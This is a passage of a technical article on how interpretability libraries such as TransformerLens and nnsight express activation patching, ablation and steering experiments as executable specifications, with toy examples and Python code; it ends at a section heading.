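# Intervention libraries as executable specifications of interpretability experiments

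## What does an intervention experiment do, and what must its specification say?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the intermediate values a trained neural network computes, in order to explain how it arrives at its outputs. One of their main tools is the intervention experiment, in which a researcher runs a model, changes some of those values partway through, and measures what happens to the output. The result gives evidence about whether the model uses the information in those values, while reading them shows only what information is present.

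Researchers mostly write these experiments in Python, using PyTorch, the software framework in which most open models run. Three libraries make the work easier. TransformerLens attaches functions to named points in a model, nnsight captures a block of the user's code and runs it together with the model, and pyvene takes a configuration, a structured list of settings. All three turn an experiment into an executable specification, one that a computer can run. To judge how well they do this, readers need some idea of what happens inside a model and what an experimenter has to specify.

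### The forward pass

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split depends on the model. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of transformer blocks.

Each block consists of an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes both layers as reading from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adding their results back into it. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Attention carries information between token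 positions, but each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After the last block, an unembedding step converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores at the last position determine the next token. One run of the model from input to output is called a forward pass.

An activation is any value that the network computes between input and output, usually a tensor (an array of numbers). Examples include the residual stream after a given block and the output of a single MLP.

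PyTorch does not normally expose these values, so researchers use hooks to access them. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls when a module, one of the network's building blocks, runs. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a forward hook receives the module, its input and its output, and any value it returns replaces the output. Registering the hook returns a handle, and PyTorch calls the hook on every later run until the researcher calls the handle's remove method.

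Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give an example in *NNsight and NDIF*, using Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". Their hook sets three neurons in layer 16 to 10 at the last token. This inverts the meaning of the model's answer, so it produces a word like "lie" instead of "truth".

### Patching, ablation and steering

Three interventions cover most of the literature. Let *a* be the activation at a chosen location, *a*(base) its value in the run that the researcher changes, and *a*(source) its value in a second run that supplies replacement values. The arrow means "takes the value".

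- Activation patching: *a*(base) ← *a*(source)
- Ablation: *a*(base) ← 0, or the mean of *a* over some dataset, or *a*(base) plus random noise
- Steering: *a*(base) ← *a*(base) + α*v*, where *v* is a chosen vector and α sets the strength of the push

After the change, the model computes everything downstream as usual.

A network with one input, *x*, and one intermediate value, *h*, can illustrate all three. Let *h* = 2*x* and *y* = 3*h* + *x*, with base input *x* = 1 and source input *x* = 4.

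| Run | *h* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Base, *x* = 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Source, *x* = 4 | 8 | 28 |
| Base, with *h* patched from the source | 8 | 25 |
| Base, with *h* set to zero | 0 | 1 |
| Base, with 0.5 added to *h* | 2.5 | 8.5 |

The patched run gives *y* = 3 × 8 + 1 = 25, although *h* has the same value as in the run that gave 28. The outputs differ because the input affects *y* both through *h* and directly through the "+ *x*" term, and the patch changes only *h*.

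These quantities have names in causal mediation analysis, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines them using patches. The total effect of moving from *x* = 1 to *x* = 4 is 28 − 7 = 21. The direct effect, which bypasses *h*, is 28 − 25 = 3. The indirect effect uses the opposite patch, which puts the base value of *h* into the source run. The output is then 3 × 2 + 4 = 10, so the indirect effect is 28 − 10 = 18.

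Because the toy network is linear, patching *h* moves the output by 18 whichever run receives it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that in real models the two directions can disagree badly. For example, a component may work only if two earlier components both supply the right value. In a run where both are wrong, patching in the right value for just one of them changes nothing, because the other is still wrong. In a run where both are right, patching in a wrong value for either one breaks the behaviour. A researcher who patched only in the first direction would conclude that neither of the earlier components matters.

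### A running example

The same kind of experiment can be small on a real model. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model, has twelve blocks and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token. An experimenter runs it on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the residual stream at the last token after block 5, counting from zero. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace the residual stream at the last token after block 5 with the saved vector, and run the remaining blocks. They measure the logit of " Paris" minus the logit of " Rome". If the patch raises that difference above its value in the unpatched Colosseum run, the vector carried something that favours Paris over Rome.

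Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use these two prompts to explain the method. They go on to rescale the logit difference so that 0 corresponds to the base run and 1 to the source run:

effect = (patched − base) / (source − base)

On the toy network's outputs the same formula gives 18/21, or about 0.86.

The gap between 25 and 28 has a counterpart in GPT-2. The patch replaces only one position, so attention in blocks 6 to 11 can still draw on the earlier positions, which carry information about the Colosseum. In a tutorial on patching with TransformerLens, StefanHex notes that replacing the residual stream at every position amounts to running the other prompt, since the later layers have no other source of information. The tutorial also shows why the choice of block matters. In its example, GPT-2 has to recall a surname from earlier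 in the sentence, and the information stays at the surname's position until it moves to the final token, mostly around layer 10. A weak effect after block 5 would therefore not show that the model lacks the fact, because the information might still be at the "Tower" position.

### What a specification must fix

| Item | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Model and revision | GPT-2 small, with the exact version of its weights and tokenizer |
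| Inputs | The two prompts, which one is the source, and whether a start-of-text token precedes them |
| Locations | Residual stream after block 5 (from zero), last token, all 768 dimensions, in both runs |
| Operation | Replace the base value with the source value |
| Order | Source run before base run; with several interventions, which comes first |
| Metric | Logit of " Paris" minus logit of " Rome" at the last position, not rescaled |
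| Software versions | PyTorch, the intervention library, the number format and the hardware |

The prose description of the running example was fairly careful for its kind, but it left out the revision of the weights, the start-of-text token and the whole last row. Published descriptions often leave out more.

Location is the part of an intervention that is described least clearly. A reader cannot tell from "we steered the model" where the vector was added. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains that Activation Addition, a standard method, adds its vector at a single token position, while its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, adds one at every position during generation. The strength of an intervention can be just as unclear. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) scales its vector to length one before multiplying by α, whereas *Steering Awareness* (2025)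 deliberately keeps the vector's original length. An α of 4 therefore adds a vector of length 4 in the first paper, but in the second the length added also depends on the original vector.

Token positions are also easy to state ambiguously, even for people who build these tools. In its opening example, *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) calls index 3 the "3rd token", but a few pages later it calls "Italy", also at index 3, the "fourth token". In the next example, the "4th token" is "is", which comes one place after the country's name. Where code accompanies the prose, readers can check the index. With the prose alone, they would have to guess and might well patch the wrong word.

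An operation's name can also leave a choice unspecified. Geiger and colleagues observe that some researchers use "activation patching" only for swapping in values from another input, while others include ablations or arbitrary transformations. They propose using it only for the swap, as a synonym for "interchange intervention". "Ablation" is imprecise too. In the toy network, zero ablation of *h* gives *y* = 1, but replacing *h* with its mean over the inputs 1 and 4 gives *y* = 16.

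Notation can leave it unclear which activation replaces which. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write a patch as the clean activation, an arrow, then the corrupted activation. The arrow could mean "replaces" or "is replaced by". Readers have to infer that it means "replaces", because the run uses the corrupted prompt and so has no clean activation to be replaced.

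Order matters when two interventions apply to the same location. Setting *h* to zero and then adding 0.5 makes the toy network output 2.5, while adding 0.5 before setting *h* to zero makes it output 1.

Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of inputs and metric can change a scientific conclusion. They compared two ways of making the corrupted run: adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, and swapping those tokens for similar ones, as when "The Colosseum" replaces "The Eiffel Tower". On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak of importance in the MLPs around layer 16, but with swapped tokens that peak was hardly visible. Across their settings for this task, the noise peaks were two to five times higher. On a second task, in which GPT-2 small has to work out which of two people received an object, different sets of attention heads appeared important under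 the two methods, even with the same metric. The choice of metric also affected the results, because measuring the probability of the right answer could miss components that hurt performance. This is partly why Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference. A paper that reports "we patched the MLPs" without giving the corruption method and metric therefore omits details that can change the finding.

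Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study found both accounts partly correct but not comparable, because the two teams had set up their experiments differently. Complete specifications would have made that difference easy to see, though they would not have shown which account was right.

The specification should also record software versions, although they may not matter when the effect is large. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) page states that results are not guaranteed to be identical across releases, individual commits or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU, even with the same random seed. PyTorch's alternative routines for computing attention add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the sum depend on the order. If an experiment adds noise, the specification should also record the random seed.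 The running example has no random step, so the risk there is a small numerical drift.

### Declarative and imperative

A specification can take two forms. A declarative one states what is to change, as data. An imperative one gives the steps that change it, as code. Here is the toy patch as data:

```
{"location": "h", "operation": "replace",
 "base_input": 1, "source_input": 4}
```

And as code:

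```
h_source = 2 * 4
x = 1
h = 2 * x
h = h_source
y = 3 * h + x
```

Wu and colleagues draw this contrast when they compare pyvene's dictionaries of settings with earlier libraries, in which interventions were code. Another program can easily inspect the data form by looking up the location and confirming that the network has an *h*. But the record can't run without a library that defines "replace", and if a later version changes that definition, the record will not show it. The code form contains its own steps and can express anything Python can, but a program reading it has to determine that the fourth line is the intervention and the rest is the model.

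### Checkable, shareable, portable

Neither form is better in general. It depends on what someone wants to do with the experiment, and three properties are worth testing separately.

A specification is *checkable* if someone can find a mistake in it without interpreting the result. One can test this by planting a mistake and seeing whether anything flags it before anyone looks at the logits. A request for block 12 of GPT-2 small should fail at once, because the model's blocks are numbered 0 to 11. Writing 6 instead of 5 is much harder to catch, because block 6 exists and the patch runs and produces a plausible number. Software can detect this mistake only if the intended block is also recorded somewhere else.

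A specification is *shareable* if someone else can rerun the experiment from it. The author can test this by giving the files to someone who cannot ask the author any questions and checking whether that person gets the same number. They should agree on a tolerance beforehand, because the same PyTorch code can give different results on different releases or platforms.

A specification is *portable* if it still picks out the same intervention when the model, the library or the machine is changed, one at a time. Running without an error is not enough. "After block 5" is halfway through GPT-2 small, but GPT-2 XL has 48 blocks, so the same instruction runs there without an error but intervenes only an eighth of the way in. A notebook packaged with a complete copy of its author's software could pass the sharing test every time and still not specify which block to patch in the larger model.

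## How does TransformerLens express an experiment with hook points?

TransformerLens expresses an intervention as the name of a place in the model paired with a Python function that changes the value there. Neel Nanda wrote the library after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, and borrowed much of the design from Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda says he wanted to keep the gap between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result as small as possible. The pairs suit that aim well, but they are less good as a record of what someone did, mainly because the function can contain any Python code.

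### Hook points

A PyTorch hook acts on the input or output of a module, but some activations are neither. The forum user evan lloyd gives the example of ROME, a method for editing the facts a language model has learned, which needs the result of a multiplication inside the MLP. In Llama, researchers can reach that value only because the next step is a module that takes it as input. If several later steps used the value, researchers would have to change the input to each one, and every one would have to be a module.

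TransformerLens gets round this by adding modules that do nothing. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* defines a HookPoint as an identity module, one that returns whatever it receives, at a named position in the model. The model's code passes activations through these modules, as in this line from TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026):

```python
embed = self.hook_embed(self.embed(tokens))
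```

Here `self.embed` turns tokens into vectors, and `self.hook_embed`, a HookPoint, returns them unchanged. A hook on `self.hook_embed` therefore acts on exactly these vectors.

The toy network from the previous section, with *h* = 2*x* and *y* = 3*h* + *x*, needs only one hook point:

```python
import torch
from transformer_lens.hook_points import HookedRootModule, HookPoint

class Toy(HookedRootModule):
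    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.hook_h = HookPoint()
        self.setup()               # gives each hook point its name

    def forward(self, x):
        h = self.hook_h(2 * x)
        return 3 * h + x

toy = Toy()
toy(torch.tensor(1.0))             # 7

def set_to_8(h, hook):
    return torch.tensor(8.0)

toy.run_with_hooks(torch.tensor(1.0),
                   fwd_hooks=[("hook_h", set_to_8)])   # 25
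```

In the first run, the tensor 2 passes through `hook_h` unchanged, and the network returns 7. In the second run, the identity step in `hook_h` again produces 2, but PyTorch then calls the attached hook, which passes the 2 to `set_to_8`. That function returns 8, which PyTorch uses in place of the 2, so the network returns 25.

GPT-2 small has hook points throughout each block. Its attention layers each contain twelve heads, which work in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights over the token positions and uses them to mix "value" vectors from those positions. Some of the names in block 5 are:

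| Name | Activation | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` | Residual stream entering the block | batch, position, 768 |
| `blocks.5.attn.hook_v` | Value vectors | batch, position, 12 heads, 64 |
| `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` | Attention weights | batch, 12 heads, position, position |
| `blocks.5.hook_mlp_out` | Output of the MLP | batch, position, 768 |
| `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | Residual stream leaving the block | batch, position, 768 |

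These names belong to HookedTransformer, the library's original model class. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a replacement, TransformerBridge, which has its own naming scheme but can still accept the old names.

### The running example

The patch from "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in" takes about a dozen lines:

```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

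model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
name = "blocks.5.hook_resid_post"

# Source run: save one vector
_, cache = model.run_with_cache("The Eiffel Tower is in",
                                names_filter=name)
saved = cache[name][:, -1, :]

# Base run: put it in
def patch_last(resid, hook):
    resid[:, -1, :] = saved
    return resid

logits = model.run_with_hooks("The Colosseum is in",
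                              fwd_hooks=[(name, patch_last)])

# Metric
paris = model.to_single_token(" Paris")
rome = model.to_single_token(" Rome")
difference = logits[0, -1, paris] - logits[0, -1, rome]
```

`run_with_cache` runs the model and returns the logits and a cache that works like a dictionary with hook names as keys. By default it keeps every activation, which can take too much memory on a large model, so the code limits the cache to one hook name. `run_with_hooks` takes a list of (hook name, function) pairs, attaches each function to the hook point with that name, runs the model once and then removes the functions.

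The index `[:, -1, :]` selects every prompt in the batch, the last token, and all 768 dimensions. It is easy to leave out, and the patching example in *The Hook System* omits it, returning the whole cached tensor. That replaces the residual stream at every position, which, as StefanHex's tutorial pointed out, amounts to running the other prompt. A reader who copied the example would find that the patch recovers the whole effect at every block, including block 5.

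### What the function receives and returns

*The Hook System* gives the signature of a hook function as:

```python
def hook_fn(tensor, *, hook): ...
```

A hook function's first argument is the activation. The second is the HookPoint itself, which TransformerLens passes by keyword, so the function must have a parameter called `hook`. Many functions ignore this parameter, but it is useful when one function serves several locations, because `hook.name` identifies the current one. Nanda's patching demo uses the name to look up the matching entry in the cache, so the same function can patch any layer.

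If the function returns a tensor, that tensor replaces the activation and should have the same shape. If the function returns None, the activation stays as it is, unless the function has overwritten part of the tensor in place. `patch_last` does this, so it would work without its last line. A function with no return statement may therefore still be an intervention, and readers have to check its body to find out.

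When several functions share a hook point, they fire in the order the user attached them, and each receives the result of the one before. Passing `prepend=True` to `add_hook` puts a function at the front instead. In the toy network, zeroing *h* and adding 0.5 to it gives 2.5 or 1, depending on the order of the two functions in the list. List order doesn't matter for functions at different hook points, because each fires when the model reaches its hook point.

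A hook function can also run more than once in a single run of the model. Nanda printed the name of each hook in GPT-2's first block as it fired, and the two hooks in the normalisation step before attention each appeared three times. A function that kept a running total at either hook would count every input three times.

#### Backward hooks

The hooks so far act on the forward pass. PyTorch can also run a backward pass, which starts from one output number, such as the loss, and works back through the network to compute gradients. The gradient at an activation measures how much that number would change for a small change in the activation. A backward hook receives the gradient at its hook point and can replace it.

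In the toy network, the gradient of *y* with respect to *x* is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7, where the 6 comes through *h* and the 1 through the direct term. A backward hook that multiplied the gradient at *h* by 0.1 would reduce this to 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. The output *y* would still be 7, because the forward pass has already finished.

`run_with_hooks` accepts backward hooks in a list called `bwd_hooks`, but it runs only a forward pass. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* therefore advises users to set `reset_hooks_end=False` so that the hooks stay in place until the backward pass is over. The gradient example in *The Hook System* neither sets this argument nor starts a backward pass, so it doesn't scale any gradients. A tidier option is to run both passes inside a `with model.hooks(...)` block, which keeps the hooks attached until the block ends.

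### An ablation and a steering edit

Ablating a head means setting its slice of a tensor to zero. Nanda's demo does this to one head in GPT-2's first attention layer:

```python
def zero_head(v, hook):
    v[:, :, 8, :] = 0
    return v

loss = model.run_with_hooks(text, return_type="loss",
                            fwd_hooks=[("blocks.0.attn.hook_v", zero_head)])
```

The ablation raises the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token, from 3.999 to 5.453 on a sentence from the abstract of the GPT-2 paper. The text above Nanda's code describes ablating head 7, but the code ablates head 8, so someone who reimplemented the experiment from the text would ablate the wrong head.

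For a steering edit, the running example already supplies a suitable vector, the difference between the two prompts' activations:

```python
_, base_cache = model.run_with_cache("The Colosseum is in",
                                     names_filter=name)
v = saved - base_cache[name][:, -1, :]
alpha = 2.0

def steer(resid, hook):
    resid[:, -1, :] += alpha * v
    return resid

steered = model.run_with_hooks("The Colosseum is in",
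                               fwd_hooks=[(name, steer)])
```

This adds the vector at the last token. Changing `-1` to `:` would make it a different experiment, adding the vector at every position, including the start-of-text token that TransformerLens puts before each prompt by default.

### Is a list of pairs a specification?

The name in each pair is easy for programs to process. A program can list every valid name from `model.hook_dict`, check a name against that list, or search scripts for those that use hook points in block 5. Other software can read the names too. For example, the Rust library candle-mi converts strings such as `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` into typed values and back.

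One limit is that different names can refer to the same activation. The residual stream leaving block 5 is the residual stream entering block 6, so patching `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` is the same intervention as patching `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre`, but a program that compared names would report a difference. This can also make a write-up confusing. Nanda patched the start of each layer and had to add a note explaining that the heads responsible for an effect were in layers 7 and 8, not 8 and 9.

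The other limit is that TransformerLens also accepts a function in place of the name. It applies the function to every hook name and attaches the hook wherever the function returns true. A filter for names ending in "pattern" matches twelve hook points in GPT-2 small, one per block, and would match more in a model with more blocks. The user can easily turn a filter back into data by running it over `model.hook_dict` and saving the matching names, but has to remember to do so.

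The function in the pair is much harder to treat as data. `patch_last` uses a variable, `saved`, that it does not define. Python looks up `saved` when the hook fires, so if a notebook user reruns the source cell with a different prompt, the hook will patch in a different vector with no visible change to the pair. Hook functions can also write to outside variables. In another of Nanda's demos, a hook leaves the model unchanged and stores its measurements in a tensor defined elsewhere in the notebook.

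Comparing functions is no easier. Python treats two separately defined functions as different even if their text is identical. Comparing their text doesn't work either, because functions with different text can perform the same intervention. For example, `steer` with `alpha` set to 1 adds the difference between the base and source vectors, which gives the same activation as `patch_last`, apart from rounding.

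Here is where the running example's code records each item that a specification should fix:

| Item | Where the code records it |
|---|---|
| Model | The loading call, without a revision |
| Inputs | The two run calls; the start-of-text token is a default |
| Module and layer | The name |
| Token position and dimensions | Inside the function |
| Operation | Inside the function |
| Replacement value | A variable, filled by an earlier call |
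| Order | The order of the lines, and of the list |
| Metric | The lines after the run |
| Software versions | Nowhere |

The list of pairs covers only the middle of this table, and even the location is split between the two halves of the pair. The defaults it leaves out can greatly change the result. On a sentence that GPT-2 small could complete with the name Claire or Mary, Nanda measured a logit difference of 6.754 with the start-of-text token and 2.782 without it, though the pairs would be the same in both cases. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* lists other omitted defaults, including the number format and some preprocessing of the weights.

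So the whole script is an executable specification, provided it runs from top to bottom in a fresh session, but the list of pairs is not. Users can narrow the gap by passing everything the function needs as an argument:

```python
from functools import partial

def patch(resid, hook, position, vector):
    resid[:, position, :] = vector
    return resid

pair = (name, partial(patch, position=-1, vector=saved))
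pair[1].keywords["position"]       # -1
```

`partial` is a standard Python tool that fixes some of a function's arguments in advance. Nanda's demo uses it to set the token position. The result is still a function, so TransformerLens accepts it, but a program can now read the position and the vector out of the pair and save them. If a lab used a small set of such functions for all its experiments, most of each experiment would be data. TransformerLens doesn't require this, though, and `patch` is still code that a reader has to understand.

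### Leftover hooks

Even a complete list of pairs describes a run only if no other hooks are active, since PyTorch hooks stay on the model until removed. `run_with_hooks` removes its hooks after the run, but `add_hook` leaves a hook in place so that it can be used over many runs, for example during training.

The documentation's main warning is about debugging. A user attaches a faulty hook, notices the mistake and attaches a corrected one, and now both are active. Suppose the user meant to add 0.5 to *h* in the toy network and typed 5:

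```python
toy.add_hook("hook_h", lambda h, hook: h + 5)
toy(torch.tensor(1.0))             # 22

toy.add_hook("hook_h", lambda h, hook: h + 0.5)
toy(torch.tensor(1.0))             # 23.5; the right answer is 8.5
```

A leftover hook can also spoil a correctly written experiment. Suppose a hook from an earlier test still sets *h* to zero when the user runs the toy patch from *x* = 4 to *x* = 1. The source run should cache *h* = 8, but the leftover hook fires before the caching hook, so the cache holds 0. The base run outputs 1 and the source run outputs 4. In the patched run, the new hook replaces 0 with 0 and the output is again 1, so the rescaled effect is (1 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0 when it should be 0.86. The user would wrongly conclude that *h* does not matter.

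How long a hook lasts depends on how the user attached it:

| Attached with | Stays until |
|---|---|
| `run_with_cache`, `run_with_hooks` or `with model.hooks(...)` | The call or block ends, unless `reset_hooks_end=False` |
| `add_hook(...)` | The user calls `reset_hooks()` or `remove_all_hook_fns()` |
| `add_hook(..., is_permanent=True)` | The user makes either call with `including_permanent=True` |

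In TransformerLens, the hooks in the first two rows are temporary. Permanent hooks are for changes that should stay in place when a researcher calls `reset_hooks()`, such as an ablation needed for a whole series of patches. The researcher can then call `reset_hooks()` often without losing the ablation, but a permanent hook they have forgotten about will also remain.

The documentation is inconsistent about which hooks `run_with_hooks` removes when it finishes. According to its reference entry, it removes all hooks, but according to the entry for `hooks`, it removes only those that it added. The second account fits better with TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.hook_points*, which describes how the library records whether each hook is permanent and which `hooks` block it belongs to. It also fits the warning in *The Hook System* that temporary hooks added with `add_hook` are not removed automatically.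 Nanda adds that an error inside a hook may stop `run_with_hooks` before it has removed anything. A script can avoid all of these problems by starting with `model.reset_hooks(including_permanent=True)` and then reattaching any permanent hooks the experiment needs.

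## How did nnsight turn an experiment into an intervention graph?

Originally, nnsight recorded each operation of an intervention as a node in a graph. The graph thus stored as data the part of an experiment that TransformerLens leaves inside a Python function. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented this design at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Later versions capture the user's source code instead, and NNsight's *Releases* (2026) mention an option for caching it. The graph is still worth understanding because it records an experiment as data much more thoroughly than a list of hooks does.

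### The definition

The paper starts from the computation graph, an idea it takes from Theano, an early deep learning library. It defines the graph as *C* = (*V*, *A*, *E*), where *V* is the set of variable nodes (values), *A* is the set of apply nodes (operations on those values) and *E* is the set of directed edges. The graph has no cycles, and every edge runs from a variable to an operation or from an operation to a variable. A value can be an input to many operations, while an operation can take many values but produces only one.

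The toy network, with *h* = 2*x* and *y* = 3*h* + *x*, has three variables and two operations:

```
x → double → h → combine → y
x → combine
```

In nnsight, the operations correspond to PyTorch modules, some of which return several values. Theano allowed an operation to have several outputs, but Appendix E of the paper shows that one is enough, because an operation can return a tuple and another can unpack it. In nnsight code, the `[0]` in `layer.output[0]` does this unpacking.

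An intervention adds a small graph of its own, *G* = (*V*′, *A*′, *E*′), which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call an intervention component. Two sets of edges connect it to the model:

- Getters go from a value in the model to an operation in the component, so they are a subset of *V* × *A*′.
- Setters go from a value in the component to an operation in the model, so they are a subset of *V*′ × *A*.

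The intervention graph is the union of all the components. Interleaving joins it to the model's graph to form a larger computation graph, *C*′.

To steer the toy network by adding 0.5 to *h*, the component needs one operation, "add 0.5", and one value, *h*\*. The getter goes from *h* to "add 0.5", and the setter goes from *h*\* to "combine", which now receives 2.5 and produces 8.5.

The definition describes interventions as adding nodes and edges, but does not mention removing any. Taken literally, it would give "combine" both the old *h* and the new one, so the setter must be meant to replace the old edge.

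A setter also leads to only one operation, so changing a value everywhere it is used can take several setters. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream leaving block 5 goes to the first normalisation step in block 6 and to the addition after block 6's attention layer. The patch in the running example changes the input to both. A graph with a setter for only one would describe a different experiment, in which the other operation still receives the old value.

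### Three neurons in Llama

The paper's main example is the one that makes Llama-3.1-8B answer with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". With nnsight it looks like this:

```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

model = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")
down = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with model.trace("The truth is the"):
    down.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
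    result = model.output.save()

top = result["logits"][0, -1].argmax()
print(model.tokenizer.decode(top))
```

The down-projection is the last step of the MLP. It turns the values of the MLP's 14,336 neurons at each token into the 4,096 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. In the `with` block, which nnsight calls a trace, the first line sets three of those neurons to 10 at the last token, and the second line keeps the model's output.

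If *u* stands for the neurons and *u*\* for their edited values, the graph is:

```
model:  ... → u → down_proj → ... → output
edit:   u → write 10 → u* → down_proj
read:   output → save
```

The edit has one getter, from *u* to "write 10", and one setter, from *u*\* to the down-projection. The read has only a getter, since it changes nothing.

### How proxies record the operations

When Python reaches the line that sets the neurons to 10, the model hasn't run and the neurons have no values. The expression `down.input` therefore returns a proxy, an object that stands in for a future value. Python lets a class define what operators such as `+` do, and nnsight defines them so that each one adds a node to the graph and returns a new proxy for the result. A bare-bones recorder that handles only addition and "greater than" takes a few lines:

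```python
class Proxy:
    def __init__(self, graph, operation, *inputs):
        self.graph = graph
        self.operation, self.inputs = operation, inputs
        graph.append(self)

    def __add__(self, other):
        return Proxy(self.graph, "add", self, other)

    def __gt__(self, other):
        return Proxy(self.graph, "greater than", self, other)

graph = []
h = Proxy(graph, "read", "h")
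steered = h + 0.5
[node.operation for node in graph]     # ['read', 'add']
```

No addition has taken place. The list now holds a plan for one.

The Llama example produces four nodes in the same way:

| Code | Node | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| `down.input` | 0: input of layer 16's down-projection | – |
| `[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10` | 1: write 10 at these indices | 0 |
| `model.output` | 2: output of the whole model | – |
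| `.save()` | 3: keep this value | 2 |

nnsight could record an experiment without the model's weights. According to the paper's Appendix B.1, it first built a placeholder model with the right modules and shapes but no parameters, and loaded the weights only when the model had to run. Users could also have nnsight check shapes during recording by using fake tensors, which have no values.

Execution starts when Python leaves the `with` block. nnsight attaches PyTorch hooks to the modules whose inputs or outputs the user asked for, here the down-projection and the whole model, and then runs the model. Just before the down-projection runs, its hook passes the real input to node 0, and node 1 writes the three 10s into it. The down-projection then runs on the changed input. When the model finishes, the other hook passes the output to node 2. If the model calls a module more than once, the nodes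 attached to it run each time.

nnsight removes its hooks after the run, so a trace shouldn't leave anything behind to spoil the next one. There is an exception. Version 0.3 added an editing context for interventions that apply to every later run, as NNsight's *Changelog* (2024) notes. A forgotten edit of that kind could do the same damage as a forgotten permanent hook in TransformerLens.

Calling `.save()` keeps a value in memory after the run. Each node has a count of the nodes that still depend on its value, and nnsight deletes the value when the count reaches zero. Otherwise, a long experiment on a large model would fill the GPU with unneeded tensors. `.save()` adds a node that depends on the value but never lowers the count, so the count never reaches zero. Leaving out `.save()` doesn't change what the model computes, but the user can't look at the result.

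### Patching, ablation and steering

Within a trace, each of the three standard interventions takes one line. In this table, `layer` is a transformer block and `v` is an ordinary PyTorch tensor:

| Intervention | Line in the trace | Operations on the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | `layer.output[0][1, 6] = layer.output[0][0, 5]` | Read one entry, write it over another |
| Ablation | `layer.mlp.output[:] = 0` | Write zeros |
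| Steering | `layer.output[0][:, -1] += 4 * v` | Read, add, write |

The patching line comes from an example in the paper's Appendix C. The example puts two prompts in one batch. Row 0 is "The Colosseum is located in the city of", and row 1 is the same sentence about the Louvre. The line copies layer 5's output at token 5 of row 0 to token 6 of row 1. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that this changes the model's answer for row 1 from "Paris" to "Rome".

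They describe 5 and 6 as the positions of the last token of each subject, but both can't be right. Their plain PyTorch version pads the shorter prompt on the left, so the prompts end together. Since both end in the same six words, the last tokens of "Colosseum" and "Louvre" must have the same index. If "Colosseum" takes four tokens, as it does in the larger Llama model that Lincroft and colleagues used, that index is 5 and the patch goes into token 6, the word "is". Both numbers would appear in the recorded graph, so a reader could find the mistake without the authors' notebook, but nnsight couldn't detect it because token 6 exists.

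When nnsight records the steering line, it doesn't keep the steering strength separate from the vector. Neither 4 nor `v` is a proxy, so Python multiplies them immediately, and the graph receives only the product, a list of 4,096 numbers. A reader could calculate the norm of the added vector from the graph, which many papers don't make clear, but couldn't tell that the author had chosen a strength of 4.

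### What the stored file has to contain

To run an experiment on someone else's machine, nnsight converted the graph to JSON, a common text format for structured data, and sent it to NDIF, a service that hosts large open models for researchers to share. The file has to contain enough to rebuild every node. For the Llama example, it could look like this (the field names are made up):

```json
{"model": "meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B",
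 "prompt": "The truth is the",
 "nodes": [
   {"id": 0, "op": "input", "module": "model.layers.16.mlp.down_proj"},
   {"id": 1, "op": "write", "target": {"node": 0},
    "index": [{"slice": "all"}, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]],
    "value": 10},
   {"id": 2, "op": "output", "module": "whole model"},
   {"id": 3, "op": "save", "target": {"node": 2}}]}
```

The file can't contain proxies or modules, so each reference to another node has to be written as a number and each module as a path. The colon in `[:, -1, ...]` needs its own code because JSON has no equivalent. A steering vector or a saved activation has to be stored as raw numbers. The file must also include the getters and setters, here as the "module" and "target" entries, because only they connect the operations to the model.

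The graph is a large improvement on TransformerLens's pair of hook name and function, because a program can read the layer, the token position, the neurons and the new value from it. This works whether the author wrote the edit directly in the trace or called a helper function, since nnsight records the operations the function carries out rather than the function itself. The graph also stores the value an outside variable had when the line ran, whereas a TransformerLens hook looks the variable up when it fires.

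The file still doesn't cover the whole experiment. In the Llama example, the step that picks the most likely next token comes after the trace, so it isn't in the graph, though the author could include it by moving it inside the `with` block. The file also omits the revision of the weights and the version of nnsight. The nnsight version can change what the same code computes. Before version 0.3, `.input` meant all of a module's inputs, but from then on it meant only the first one. One of the paper's own examples, which trains a small add-on to a layer, still has `input[0][0]`. This selects the whole first input under the old meaning, but only the first token of the first prompt under the new one. The shapes fit in both cases, so with the new version the code would run and add the same vector at every position of every prompt.

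### Which graphs are valid?

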